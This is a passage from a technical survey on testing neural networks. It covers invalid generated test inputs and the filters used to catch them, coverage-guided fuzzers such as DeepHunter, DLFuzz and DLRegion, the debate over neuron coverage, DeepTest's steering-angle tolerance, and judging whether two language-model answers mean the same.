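Invalid tests make up a larger share of the alarms than of all generated tests, as in the earlier example with 20 invalid pairs. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language models and an image generator to alter pictures. People found that 299 of 300 altered pictures had kept their label, but when they looked at 100 pictures that the classifier had got wrong, they considered only 82.7% valid. A tester therefore has to sample from the alarms, because a random sample of all the changed inputs can show almost nothing wrong even when one in six reported failures is false.

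Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) is often quoted for its finding that 42% of generated tests are invalid on average. In the worst cases, the share ranged from 73% to 100% across the three tools studied. The paper counted a test as invalid if a second network flagged it as too unlike the training data, so these figures mean something different from Riccio and Tonella's, which relied on people to judge the pictures.

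The two definitions give very different results. For DLFuzz on handwritten digits, the network that Dola and colleagues used rejected between 36% and 46% of the tests for three of the four classifiers and under 1% for the fourth. A different kind of network that they tried in its place rejected all of the tests. Yet Riccio and Tonella's assessors could read every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used separately generated tests, but the 42% is clearly not an estimate of how many tests people would find unreadable.

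Dola and colleagues also found that invalid tests scored at least as high as valid ones in 72% of their comparisons of coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal activity the tests exercise. Rewarding coverage therefore does not in itself steer a search away from invalid tests.

### What each filter gets wrong

Testers have several ways to keep invalid tests out, and each makes mistakes in both directions.

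| Remedy | Valid tests it may reject | Invalid tests it may admit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pixel distance | A strongly brightened but readable digit | A digit altered by one short stroke |
| Check against the training distribution | A readable picture in an unfamiliar style | A typical picture of a different label |
| Limits inside an image generator | An unusual but recognisable picture | A realistic picture whose label has drifted |
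| Threshold fitted to human judgements | A readable picture with a low similarity score | A similar-looking picture that has lost a vital detail |

Tools most commonly try to keep the correct answer unchanged by limiting the distance between the changed input and the original, called the seed. DeepHunter's rule is one such limit. Many other tools limit the largest change in any pixel or the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Riccio and Tonella recommend that tools that alter pixels limit the total distance from the seed, because some tools limit only the size of each step, so the changes can add up over many steps.

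The main drawback of a distance limit is that some faults can never be found within it. Dunn and colleagues deliberately trained faults into networks, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. The natural test is to change the sky and see whether the label changes, but that alters a large part of the picture by a large amount, which exceeds a tight limit.

A distribution check tests whether an input resembles the training data. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds digits well and other pictures badly, so the check rejects any picture it rebuilds badly. Dola and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated digits from pictures of clothing, but that cut-off may not separate readable digits from unreadable ones.

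Riccio and Tonella compared this filter and a similar one, SelfOracle, with their human assessors. The filters agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but did very poorly in some cases. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues' filter rejected 65 pictures, all of which people could read. It accepted 28, including all 18 that people could not read. DeepXplore often leaves a digit readable but changes the black background that every training picture has. It also turns some pictures almost entirely white or black, which an autoencoder can probably rebuild easily. On photographs, both filters accepted everything, including pictures that people described as showing no real object.

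Distribution checks also don't test whether a changed input keeps its label. Both filters accepted all of Sinvad's house-number images, although only 9% of the valid ones had kept their label. The filters were working correctly, because a clear picture of a 1 fits the training data even if it was made from a different digit. A distribution check alone therefore cannot make a consistency test valid.

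Dola and colleagues built the check into a test generator, which searches for inputs that both change the prediction and score well on the autoencoder. It produced 5.6 times as many valid tests as DeepXplore for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. But the same autoencoder also determined which tests were valid, so the comparison doesn't show that people would find more of the generator's tests readable.

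Image generators avoid some of these problems because they are trained to produce realistic pictures. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and a tester can alter the code or the values computed from it. The results depend on how far these values move from those seen in training. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it lets them leave the training range. Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues, keeps them within it. All 20 of its pizza pictures were valid and still showed pizza, while only 60% of Sinvad's were valid. On digits, however, about half of the pictures from Feature Perturbations no longer showed the original digit, so keeping pictures realistic does not guarantee that they keep their labels.

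Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a control called truncation, which pulls each latent code towards the average code:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here $w$ is the original code, $\bar{w}$ is the average, and $\psi$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $\psi = 1$ the code stays the same, and at $\psi = 0.5$ it moves halfway to the average. Lower values of $\psi$ generally give more typical pictures with less variety.

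They generated tests near the point where a classifier changes its answer, screened them automatically for similarity and for the classifier's confidence, and then had people judge whether 25 pictures per setting were valid. People accepted 44% of the handwritten digits without truncation, 80% at $\psi = 0.6$, and 68% at $\psi = 0.5$. Between the first two settings, a standard measure of the differences between the accepted pictures fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The best setting is uncertain because 44% and 80% are only 11 and 20 pictures out of 25. For photographs in the style of CIFAR-10, people accepted between 52% and 68% at every setting, so they rejected about a third or more of the photographs that had passed automatic screening.

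Another approach is to fit a threshold to human judgements. People mark some pairs of original and changed pictures as valid or invalid, and the tester then finds the similarity score that best separates the valid pairs from the invalid ones. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hu and colleagues did this with visual information fidelity, a measure of how much information the two pictures share. Similarity scores vary a lot between collections of pictures, so a threshold that works for pets and vehicles may fail for power lines.

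Similarity scores can also fail to reflect changes to small but important details. A pedestrian takes up few pixels, so removing one may hardly affect the score for the whole picture. In *DILLEMA*'s driving tests, people agreed that the alteration had preserved the road in 98.9% of cases but pedestrians in only 84.6%, though the pedestrian figure is weak evidence because it comes from just 13 pictures.

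*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses an automatic detector to check whether the labelled object is still in the picture. On 699 generated pictures, the detector and the human participants agreed on 521, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 pictures that did contain the object and passed 79 that did not. Only the human answers revealed these errors, so the detector has its own oracle problem.

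The best results come from combining several scores and asking people about the doubtful cases. Ghobari and colleagues worked with a company that inspects power grids and adds artificial snow, fog and rain to its pictures. Some of the snow was so heavy that even an expert could not have seen a fault in the equipment. Their method computes 13 similarity scores for each pair of original and altered pictures and trains a simple classifier on pairs that people have already judged. It accepts the high-confidence classifications, sends some of the remaining pairs to a person, retrains on the answers, and repeats until no pairs are left. Its average accuracy was 97%, at least 12.9% better than either of two single-score methods given the same amount of human work. It needs new human judgements for each new collection of pictures, but this is usually much less work than labelling every test.

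### Text, audio and source code

In text, the simplest change is to replace a word with a synonym. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review should not affect a model that decides whether the review is favourable. But whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "The sets look cheap" is a complaint, and "the sets look inexpensive" is much less of one. Rewording whole sentences, a common way to test language models, carries the same risk of changing the meaning, on a larger scale. Text has no good counterpart to pixel distance, since inserting the single word "not" can make a favourable review unfavourable, while rewriting every sentence may not change the review's verdict.

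For speech recognition, a tester can add quiet background noise or play a recording 5% faster, and the transcript should stay the same. Xie and colleagues note that a fuzzer should discard speech that people cannot make out, just as it should discard unrecognisable pictures. Which changes are acceptable also depends on the task. Simply playing a recording faster also raises its pitch, which is harmless if the model transcribes the words but may not be if it estimates the speaker's age.

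Source code is the easiest case in one respect, because programming languages have exact rules. Consistently renaming a local variable to an unused name does not change what an ordinary program computes, so it should not change a model's prediction of whether the program has a security flaw. But the same change removes evidence that a model could reasonably use if its task is to suggest good variable names.

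Even exact rules can be applied incorrectly. For example, a tester might rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop by moving the step that increases the counter to the end of the loop's body. If the body contains a `continue` statement, which skips the rest of the body, the new loop can skip the increase and run forever. Running both versions on the same inputs, with a time limit, would catch this mistake. There is no equivalent check for a changed photograph.

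## Searching for prediction changes: DeepHunter, DLFuzz and DLRegion

Most changes to an input that are mild enough to keep its correct label also leave the model's prediction the same. DeepHunter, DLFuzz and DLRegion are designed to find the exceptions faster than trying changes at random. DeepHunter makes random changes and builds on those that make the network behave in a new way. DLFuzz and DLRegion calculate which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to move the model towards a different prediction. All three also aim to increase some form of neuron coverage, but researchers disagree about whether that helps.

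### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary programs often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. Low coverage is informative because tests can't expose a fault in a line they never run. Code coverage is little help in testing a neural network, which runs almost the same code for every input. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, therefore counted neurons instead of lines. Each neuron in a layer computes one of the layer's output numbers.

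Let $T$ be a set of tests and $N$ the set of all neurons in the network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $\mathrm{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. Coverage depends heavily on $t$, so a coverage figure means little without it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage in eight networks on unaltered pictures. It averaged 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

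The analogy with code coverage is also loose. A line of code that has never run is untested, but a neuron that has never exceeded 0.75 may already have produced every value it will produce in use. A single test can also mark a neuron as covered without showing how the network behaves at the neuron's other values. Later measures try to be more precise, and DeepHunter's main experiment compared six coverage measures.

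| Measure | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | An output above the threshold, for each neuron |
| k-multisection coverage | Each of $k$ sections of the range that a neuron's output had in training |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below or above that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above that range |
| Top-k coverage | A place among the $k$ most active neurons of the layer, for each neuron |
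| Bottom-k coverage | A place among the $k$ least active neurons of the layer, for each neuron |

### DeepHunter's loop

DeepHunter starts from labelled pictures, called seeds, that the model classifies correctly. It changes these seeds to generate tests, and each changed picture inherits its seed's label. This saves people from labelling thousands of generated tests, but the tool still needs a labelled collection of seeds.

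An early version of the DeepHunter paper, *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), groups the seeds into batches, since a network can process many pictures together almost as quickly as one. The batches go into a pool, and the tool repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. Pick a batch from the pool, favouring batches that it has seldom used.
2. Decide how many changed copies to make of each picture. Pictures that have changed little so far get more copies, because the limits on change leave them more room.
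3. Make the copies with random transformations, within the limits of DeepHunter's acceptance rule.
4. Run the model on the copies and look for changed labels.
5. Put the copies that passed into a new batch and measure its coverage. If the batch covers something new, add it to the pool.

The rule for picking a batch depends on $f(B)$, the number of times the tool has already used batch $B$:

$$P(B) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{f(B)}{\gamma}\right)$$

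The tool is more likely to pick a batch with a higher $P(B)$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly a batch loses priority, and $p_{\min}$ is the minimum value of $P(B)$, so the tool can still pick old batches. With $\gamma = 20$ and $p_{\min} = 0.2$, for example, $P(B)$ is 1 for an unused batch, 0.6 after 8 uses, and 0.2 from 16 uses onwards.

The failure check in step 4 is the inconsistency oracle applied to seeds with known labels. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a demonstration paper for the tool, Xie, Chen and colleagues count a changed prediction as an error when the model classified the seed correctly, so the only remaining doubt is whether the change to the input was valid. In the published version of the main paper, Xie and colleagues report that, in the best case, 98% of the generated tests kept the seed's meaning.

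Only passing pictures become new seeds. This keeps the chain of comparisons valid, because the model still gives every picture in the pool its original, correct label. The tool can also reach a failure in several steps. For example, a slightly brightened picture may pass and enter the pool, and a later blurred copy of it may fail, although neither change alone would have caused a failure. Xie, Chen and colleagues also suggest keeping passing pictures with high coverage to test later versions of the model, in case an update breaks something that used to work.

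To judge in step 5 whether a batch covers anything new, the early version counts how many of the batch's pictures cover each neuron and sorts these counts into ranges, called buckets. A batch adds coverage if it moves some neuron into a bucket that no earlier batch had reached. The idea comes from fuzzers for ordinary programs, which treat running a loop twice instead of once as new behaviour but ignore the difference between 100 times and 101. The later demonstration tool keeps a simpler record for standard networks, with a 1 for each item that some picture has covered and a 0 for the rest.

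### How many failures DeepHunter found

The 2018 experiment used three image datasets and seven models. The researchers ran the tool on each model for 24 hours with each of the six coverage measures, a total of 42 days of running time. They started from 1,000 seeds per model, or 500 for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Across all seven models, the number of failing tests ranged from about 19,500 with plain neuron coverage to about 54,200 with bottom-k coverage. There were at most 7,000 seeds, so bottom-k coverage produced more than seven failing tests per seed on average. Many of these tests are presumably variants of one another, and the totals don't give the number of distinct faults.

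With plain neuron coverage, the count in that experiment for ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, was zero. It is hard to believe that a day of random changes to 1,000 photographs never changed a prediction. The seeds had probably already activated every neuron that similar pictures can activate, so nothing the fuzzer made counted as new, however the model responded. If so, the zero reflects a limit of the coverage measure and is not evidence that the model is free of errors. It also lowers the total for plain neuron coverage, so the gap between 19,500 and 54,200 is partly due to one model on which coverage could not guide the search.

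Huang, Sun and colleagues make the same complaint more generally in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*. They point out that a few inputs can bring some coverage measures to 100%. Once a measure reaches 100%, it can't guide the rest of the search.

The results in the demonstration paper let us compare ways to choose the next seed. The tool ran on LeNet-4, a small classifier of handwritten digits, starting from 500 correctly classified pictures. Each run had 2,000 rounds of about 0.24 seconds, or about eight minutes. All the runs in the table used plain neuron coverage to decide which new seeds to keep.

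| How the tool chose the next seed | Failing tests |
|---|---|
| Newest first, as in the tool DeepTest | 677 |
| Newest first, as in the tool TensorFuzz | 680 |
| At random, with equal chances | 2,030 |
| DeepHunter's rule, favouring seldom-used seeds | 2,096 |

Avoiding the newest-first rules tripled the count, but DeepHunter's own formula raised it only about 3% above what uniform random selection achieved. Xie, Chen and colleagues give one count for each setting and don't report variation over repeated runs, so the 3% difference could easily be chance. The newest seeds probably do badly because they already carry several changes and the acceptance rule leaves little room for more. A fuzzer that keeps choosing them also ends up testing variants of only a few original pictures.

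### DeepXplore and DLFuzz

DeepHunter changes pictures at random and only afterwards checks whether a change was useful. A tester with access to the model's parameters can do better by computing a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast a chosen quantity would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, but a gradient-guided test generator keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

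DeepXplore uses gradients for differential testing. It gives the same image to several models that perform the same task and alters the image until one model's prediction differs from the others'. It also tries to activate neurons that have not yet been active.

An advantage of this design is that the change doesn't have to preserve the original label, because all the models receive the same changed picture. The picture only needs to have one correct label. If a handwritten 5 turns into a clear 6, every model should now predict "6", and a disagreement still proves that at least one of them is wrong. However, the tester needs several models for the same task, and they must not all share the same mistakes.

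*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) was designed to remove the need for extra models by comparing one model's answers before and after a small change. The test depends on the change being valid, so the changes are meant to be too faint for people to see.

To find such a change, it follows the gradient of this objective:

$$\mathrm{obj} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j$$

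Here $c$ is the model's confidence in its original label, and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are its confidences in the $k$ next most likely labels. Raising the first part of the objective makes the original label less likely and the other $k$ labels more likely. The values $n_1, \dots, n_m$ are the outputs of $m$ neurons that DLFuzz tries to activate, and $\lambda$ sets their weight in the objective. DLFuzz uses $k = 4$ and $m = 10$ by default.

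The photograph from the first section has probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for fox, so with $k = 2$ the first part is $0.259 + 0.035 - 0.705 = -0.411$. If two target neurons have outputs of 0.1 and 0.3, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the neurons add 0.2, for a total of −0.211. If a faint change to the photograph then moves the probabilities to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 and the neurons to 0.2 and 0.6, the total rises to 0.50. The prediction is now "dog", so DLFuzz reports a failure.

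The neurons would have contributed the same rise of 0.2 even if the probabilities had not changed. With a large $\lambda$, the search can therefore score well by activating neurons without changing the prediction.

For each picture, DLFuzz computes the gradient, adds a small change in that direction, and runs the model again. It keeps the changed picture as a new seed if it raises neuron coverage and is close enough to the original. If the model's label has changed, DLFuzz records a failure and moves on to the next seed.

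The tool's published listing takes the reference label from the current seed, not from the original picture, and adds a picture to the list of seeds before checking whether the label has changed. If the listing is read literally, a misclassified picture can become a seed, and a later change that restores the correct answer would then count as a failure. A reimplementation can avoid this by storing the original picture's label once and comparing every later label with it. The listing also applies the distance limit only to pictures that it keeps as seeds, so a tester should apply the limit to the reported failures as well.

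Guo, Jiang and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three digit classifiers and three ImageNet classifiers, using 20 randomly chosen pictures for each. DLFuzz found 135% to 585% more failing inputs, with changes 90% smaller on average, and reached 1.1% to 5.6% higher neuron coverage. It usually took less time per failing input, but it took 59% longer on ResNet50, the network with the most neurons, because choosing among 94,056 neurons is slow.

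DLFuzz's failure counts are higher partly because of how the tools work. In the comparison with the largest gain, DeepXplore found 13 failing inputs and DLFuzz found 89. DLFuzz can report several failures from one original picture, and it must have done so here because there were only 20 pictures. It also counts a failure when one model's prediction changes after the picture is altered, whereas DeepXplore looks for inputs on which different models disagree.

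The experiments don't settle how much neuron coverage helps DLFuzz find failures, because they don't include a run with $\lambda = 0$, which would remove the neurons from the objective. Guo, Jiang and colleagues did compare four ways of choosing the target neurons: those that earlier tests had activated often, those activated rarely, those with large weights, and those close to the activation threshold. All four raised coverage by similar amounts, even though the first two are opposites, so the choice probably doesn't matter much.

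The team also looked at all 366 failing inputs and found none whose content had changed. Riccio and Tonella's results for DLFuzz were similar on handwritten digits but much worse on house numbers. DLFuzz does not require labelled seeds, but without labels a tester can't tell from an alarm which prediction is wrong.

### DLRegion

In *DLRegion*, Tao, Tao and colleagues (2023) still use the gradient and compare a single model's answer with its earlier one, but they choose the seeds and neurons differently. Three of them later described the method in Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage-guided testing.

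DLRegion ranks the seeds by the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label and starts with the lowest. A picture classified as a cat with a probability of 0.51 usually needs a smaller change to alter the prediction than one with a probability of 0.99, because the lead over the next most likely label is smaller.

DLRegion then chooses which neurons to activate. It divides the neurons into regions based on their outputs in training. For each picture, it takes the region with the most active neurons and targets either random neurons there, those that earlier tests activated least often, or those they activated most often. As in DLFuzz, the objective combines activating these neurons with making the current prediction less certain. DLRegion keeps a changed picture as a seed only if it adds coverage and stays within a set distance of the original.

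Tao (2023) published the code package *DLRegion_master*, which covers handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and house numbers. For the digits and CIFAR-10, it contains 50 seeds that the model classified correctly and the sets of 20 chosen from them using the selection strategies.

Starting with low-confidence seeds is a sensible way to find failures quickly, but it has two side effects. If a tester picks the 20 pictures out of 50 on which the model is least certain, the share that fail will overestimate how often the model fails on ordinary pictures, probably by a lot. These pictures are also often hard for people to read, so a small change is more likely to make the correct label doubtful, especially with house numbers.

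The four tools differ mainly in what they start from and what they compare.

| Tool | Starting pictures | What it compares | How it makes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | Labelled, and correctly classified | One model, before and after the change | At random; coverage decides which results to keep |
| DeepXplore | Labels not needed | Several models on the same picture | By gradient, towards disagreement and inactive neurons |
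| DLFuzz | Labels not needed | One model, before and after the change | By gradient, towards rival labels and chosen neurons |
| DLRegion | Correctly classified, least certain first | One model, before and after the change | By gradient, towards uncertainty and neurons in one region |

### Whether coverage helps to find failures

Some of the evidence for coverage guidance comes from the same eight-minute runs on LeNet-4. Xie, Chen and colleagues also ran DeepHunter without coverage guidance and compared the number of failing tests.

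| Coverage measure | Failing tests |
|---|---|
| None | 390 |
| k-multisection | 1,124 |
| Boundary | 1,743 |
| Strong activation | 1,858 |
| Top-k | 2,032 |
| Plain neuron coverage | 2,096 |

Guidance multiplied the count by three to five. But a guided run keeps changed pictures and changes them again, so its pictures drift further from the originals and fail more often. The paper doesn't report which changed pictures, if any, the unguided run kept. If it kept none, the difference may come from the accumulated changes and have little to do with neurons. A fairer control would keep the same number of changed pictures but choose them at random.

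The ranking of the measures also varies between experiments. Plain neuron coverage came last in the 24-hour runs of 2018 and first here. The saturation on ResNet-20 may partly explain the reversal, but these results don't show that any one measure is the best.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They took two standard attacks, which use gradients to find small changes that make a model err, and added a reward for spreading activity more evenly over the neurons of a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They varied the strength of the reward and other settings to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each, for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of pictures that fooled the network.

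Of these 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive (above 0.7), both from the same digit classifier under the same attack. Another 33 were negative, and 8 had no value. Higher coverage usually went with less natural pictures. Of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and only one was strongly positive. In 21 cases, higher coverage went with predictions more concentrated on a few labels.

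These results count against neuron coverage as a target, but they apply more to some tools than to others. As the researchers raised the weight on the reward from 0 to 100,000, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some loss is to be expected when one search has two goals, as in DLFuzz's formula. DeepHunter uses coverage only to decide which passing pictures to keep, a use this experiment did not test. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a lack of correlation, not of causation, and say that they don't consider neuron coverage useless. They warn against making it *the* objective of test generation.

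Guo and colleagues' survey reviews other studies that evaluate DeepHunter more directly. In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared it with a standard gradient attack, and Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models and data. The gradient attack found more errors, but retraining a model on the failures from one method did not fix the failures that the other found. This is a fairly good argument for running both, since a method that finds fewer failures may still find different ones.

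Of these studies, the one by Zhou and colleagues (2025) is the most relevant to testers who use metamorphic relations. They checked whether the share of tests that violate a metamorphic relation rises with coverage. For label-preserving changes, this share is the disagreement rate. The share rose with coverage for some coverage measures, but the correlation was not consistent across relations, datasets and test set sizes.

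Coverage also seems to matter less outside deliberate attacks. An early study by Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between coverage and the misclassification rate on natural pictures. They attributed the apparent success of high-coverage tests to the attack-like way the tools generate them. If they are right, a tool like DLFuzz finds prediction changes mainly through the term that pushes the picture towards a rival label, and the neuron term adds little.

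The developers of these tools surprisingly seldom check whether coverage guidance itself makes a difference. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies of coverage-guided generators that report the number of failing inputs or their share of the total, but only eight that examine the effect of the guidance.

### Better measures of coverage

Some evidence supports the argument that the early coverage measures were crude and that a better one would do more. Surprise coverage, which measures how far the network's activity on a test departs from its activity on the training data, tracks errors better than counts of active neurons do. According to Guo and colleagues' survey, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed this with test sets of equal size that contained different shares of attack pictures. But a picture that a change has ruined may also be unlike the training data, so a fuzzer that rewards surprise could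 collect invalid tests along with real failures.

In 2023, Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed another replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and rises as the tests spread the network's activity more widely. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. For a layer, it is the sum of the neurons' variances and the absolute covariances between neurons, divided by the square of the number of neurons. Absolute covariance measures how strongly two neurons' outputs vary together. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

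Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this is not a measure of coverage, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

Yuan's team dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of ±10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If the outputs of ±5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, and all four tests count. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times for each of six combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, the lowest score was 10.4% below the highest.

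NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't tell from the score when to stop. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the network's last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on the score.

These objections matter more when NLC is used to measure whether testing is complete than when it is used in a fuzzer. A fuzzer only has to decide whether to keep each new picture, and its results depend on the order of events anyway. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide a test generator, except for the problem of falling scores, and they consider the part of the original study that tested this use properly designed.

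They argue more generally that a test set's coverage is different from its power to reveal faults, since a few difficult pictures can expose many errors while covering little, and a large set of easy ones can cover a lot without exposing any. Their example uses 101 copies of models to which a program had added artificial faults. Ordinary test pictures detected 44 of the faulty copies. The same kind of pictures with small attack-like changes, all too weak to alter the original model's prediction, detected 46. The difference is too small to rank the two sets, but Yuan's team had assumed that the altered pictures must be the weaker tests, and here they were not.

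Kim and colleagues also complain that nearly all research on coverage treats adversarial images as the only faults. Developers make other mistakes, such as errors in the model's code or badly chosen training settings, and a coverage measure could be good at exposing those. Nobody has a comprehensive collection of real faults to test this, so artificial faults are the best available substitute.

Newer fuzzers take several approaches. Huang and colleagues guide the search by what neurons respond to and report 21% to 61% more triggered faults than the best of 12 earlier coverage measures. *AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes choosing diverse seeds, which fits the large effect of seed selection in the DeepHunter runs. *MCM-DeepFuzz* (2026) still combines six coverage criteria. Researchers mostly compare each new tool with older coverage-guided tools, and better results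 than those tools can't show that coverage was helping them.

A tester can find out whether coverage guidance helps with a particular model by running a fairly small experiment. The tester runs the fuzzer once with coverage guidance and once with random selection that keeps the same number of passing pictures. Both runs use the same seeds, transformations, running time and limits on total change. The tester repeats both several times with different random choices, has people check a sample of the alarms from each method, and compares how many of the original seeds led to at least one valid failure. If the guided runs aren't clearly ahead, the time spent measuring coverage would be better spent making more changes.

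## Comparing outputs that are not single labels

DeepHunter, DLFuzz and DLRegion report a failure when a label changes. Many models return other kinds of output, such as a number, a paragraph, or a randomly sampled answer. Two such outputs can differ without either being wrong, so the tester has to decide how much or what kind of difference counts as a failure.

### Steering angles and DeepTest's tolerance

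A network that steers a car takes a picture of the road and returns an angle. If adding fog to the picture changes the angle from 3.0 to 3.1 degrees, nobody would call that a failure, but a change from 3 degrees right to 20 degrees left could put the car off the road. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three such networks, which had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition. Its changes to the road pictures included rotation, brightening, blurring, and artificial rain and fog.

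They considered requiring exactly the same angle before and after the change, but a car can safely take slightly different angles, so that rule would raise many false alarms. Their actual rule accepts the angle for changed picture $i$ if

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the recorded human angle for the original picture and $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the changed one. $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, the squared error on a changed picture may be up to five times the average on the originals.

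The networks' angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees. One network, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06, so $\lambda = 5$ allows it an error of $\sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.55$, or nearly 14 degrees. The table shows how the total number of reported failures across the three networks falls as $\lambda$ rises.

| $\lambda$ | Error allowed for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
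| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 11° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the model's error on each changed picture can be no larger than its average error on the originals, a limit that some of the originals also exceed. At $\lambda = 10$, the rule accepts a steering angle that is 19 degrees off, on a car whose steering turns only 25 degrees each way. Tian and colleagues chose 5, checked the reports by hand, and found 130 false alarms among 6,339 (about 2%), though the rate for the simple changes was 27 out of 330 (8%). They did not count the failures that the rule missed, so the check can't show that 5 was the best choice.

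Tying the tolerance to a network's own error makes the test easier for less accurate networks. Epoch, the least accurate of the three, had a mean squared error of 0.10, which gives it a tolerance of almost 18 degrees at $\lambda = 5$. A tester who wants to compare networks should set one limit in degrees for all of them.

Tian and colleagues also filtered the simple changes. They dropped a change at a given strength if it moved the network's mean squared error by more than a set amount (0.03 in the table), in order to exclude changes such as a 30-degree rotation, after which the correct steering angle may be different. But the filter also excludes any change that leaves the correct angle the same and causes large errors on most pictures, which is arguably the worst kind of failure.

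DeepTest's rule needs a recorded steering angle for every seed, so it is an accuracy check on changed pictures. *DeepRoad* (2018) instead uses a metamorphic relation between the network's own outputs. Adding fog should leave the angle the same, and mirroring a picture of an empty road should reverse the angle's sign.

A network can pass one kind of rule and fail the other. Suppose the recorded angle is 0 and both rules allow a difference of 6 degrees. A network that steers 10 degrees left with and without fog fails the rule based on recorded angles but passes the one that compares outputs. A network that steers 5 degrees left in clear weather and 5 degrees right in fog passes the first rule, because both angles are within 6 degrees of 0, but fails the second, because they are 10 degrees apart.

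Even without recorded angles, a tester can detect errors by comparing two outputs. If the correct value is the same for both inputs and the outputs differ by $d$, at least one output is off by $d/2$ or more. Two outputs with acceptable errors of up to $a$ can differ by as much as $2a$, so a tester who accepts errors of up to 3 degrees should set the tolerance at 6 degrees. Any larger difference then proves that at least one output has an unacceptable error, as long as the change to the input was valid.

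### Judging whether two answers mean the same

Differences between texts have no obvious unit of measurement comparable to degrees. A language model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" one time and "It's Paris" the next, and a character-by-character comparison would count this as a failure. The tester therefore needs a person or, more usually, another language model to judge whether the answers mean the same thing.

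Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. They give a language model the question and both answers, then ask whether the first answer implies the second, and then whether the second implies the first.

Some of this judge's mistakes come from the definition. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date, so the judge put the answers in different groups and the method flagged the model as uncertain, although none of the answers was wrong. Accepting one-way implication would fix this case but cause mistakes in others. For example, "in Paris" implies "in France", but a model that alternates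 between them might not know the city.

A paraphrase test puts the same question in several wordings and has the judge compare the answers. The result can be wrong because a paraphrase may ask something slightly different or the judge may misread an answer. The model's answer may also vary when the wording stays the same, because of random sampling, the hardware, or the other requests being processed. The tester should therefore also repeat the original wording to measure how much the answers vary without paraphrasing.

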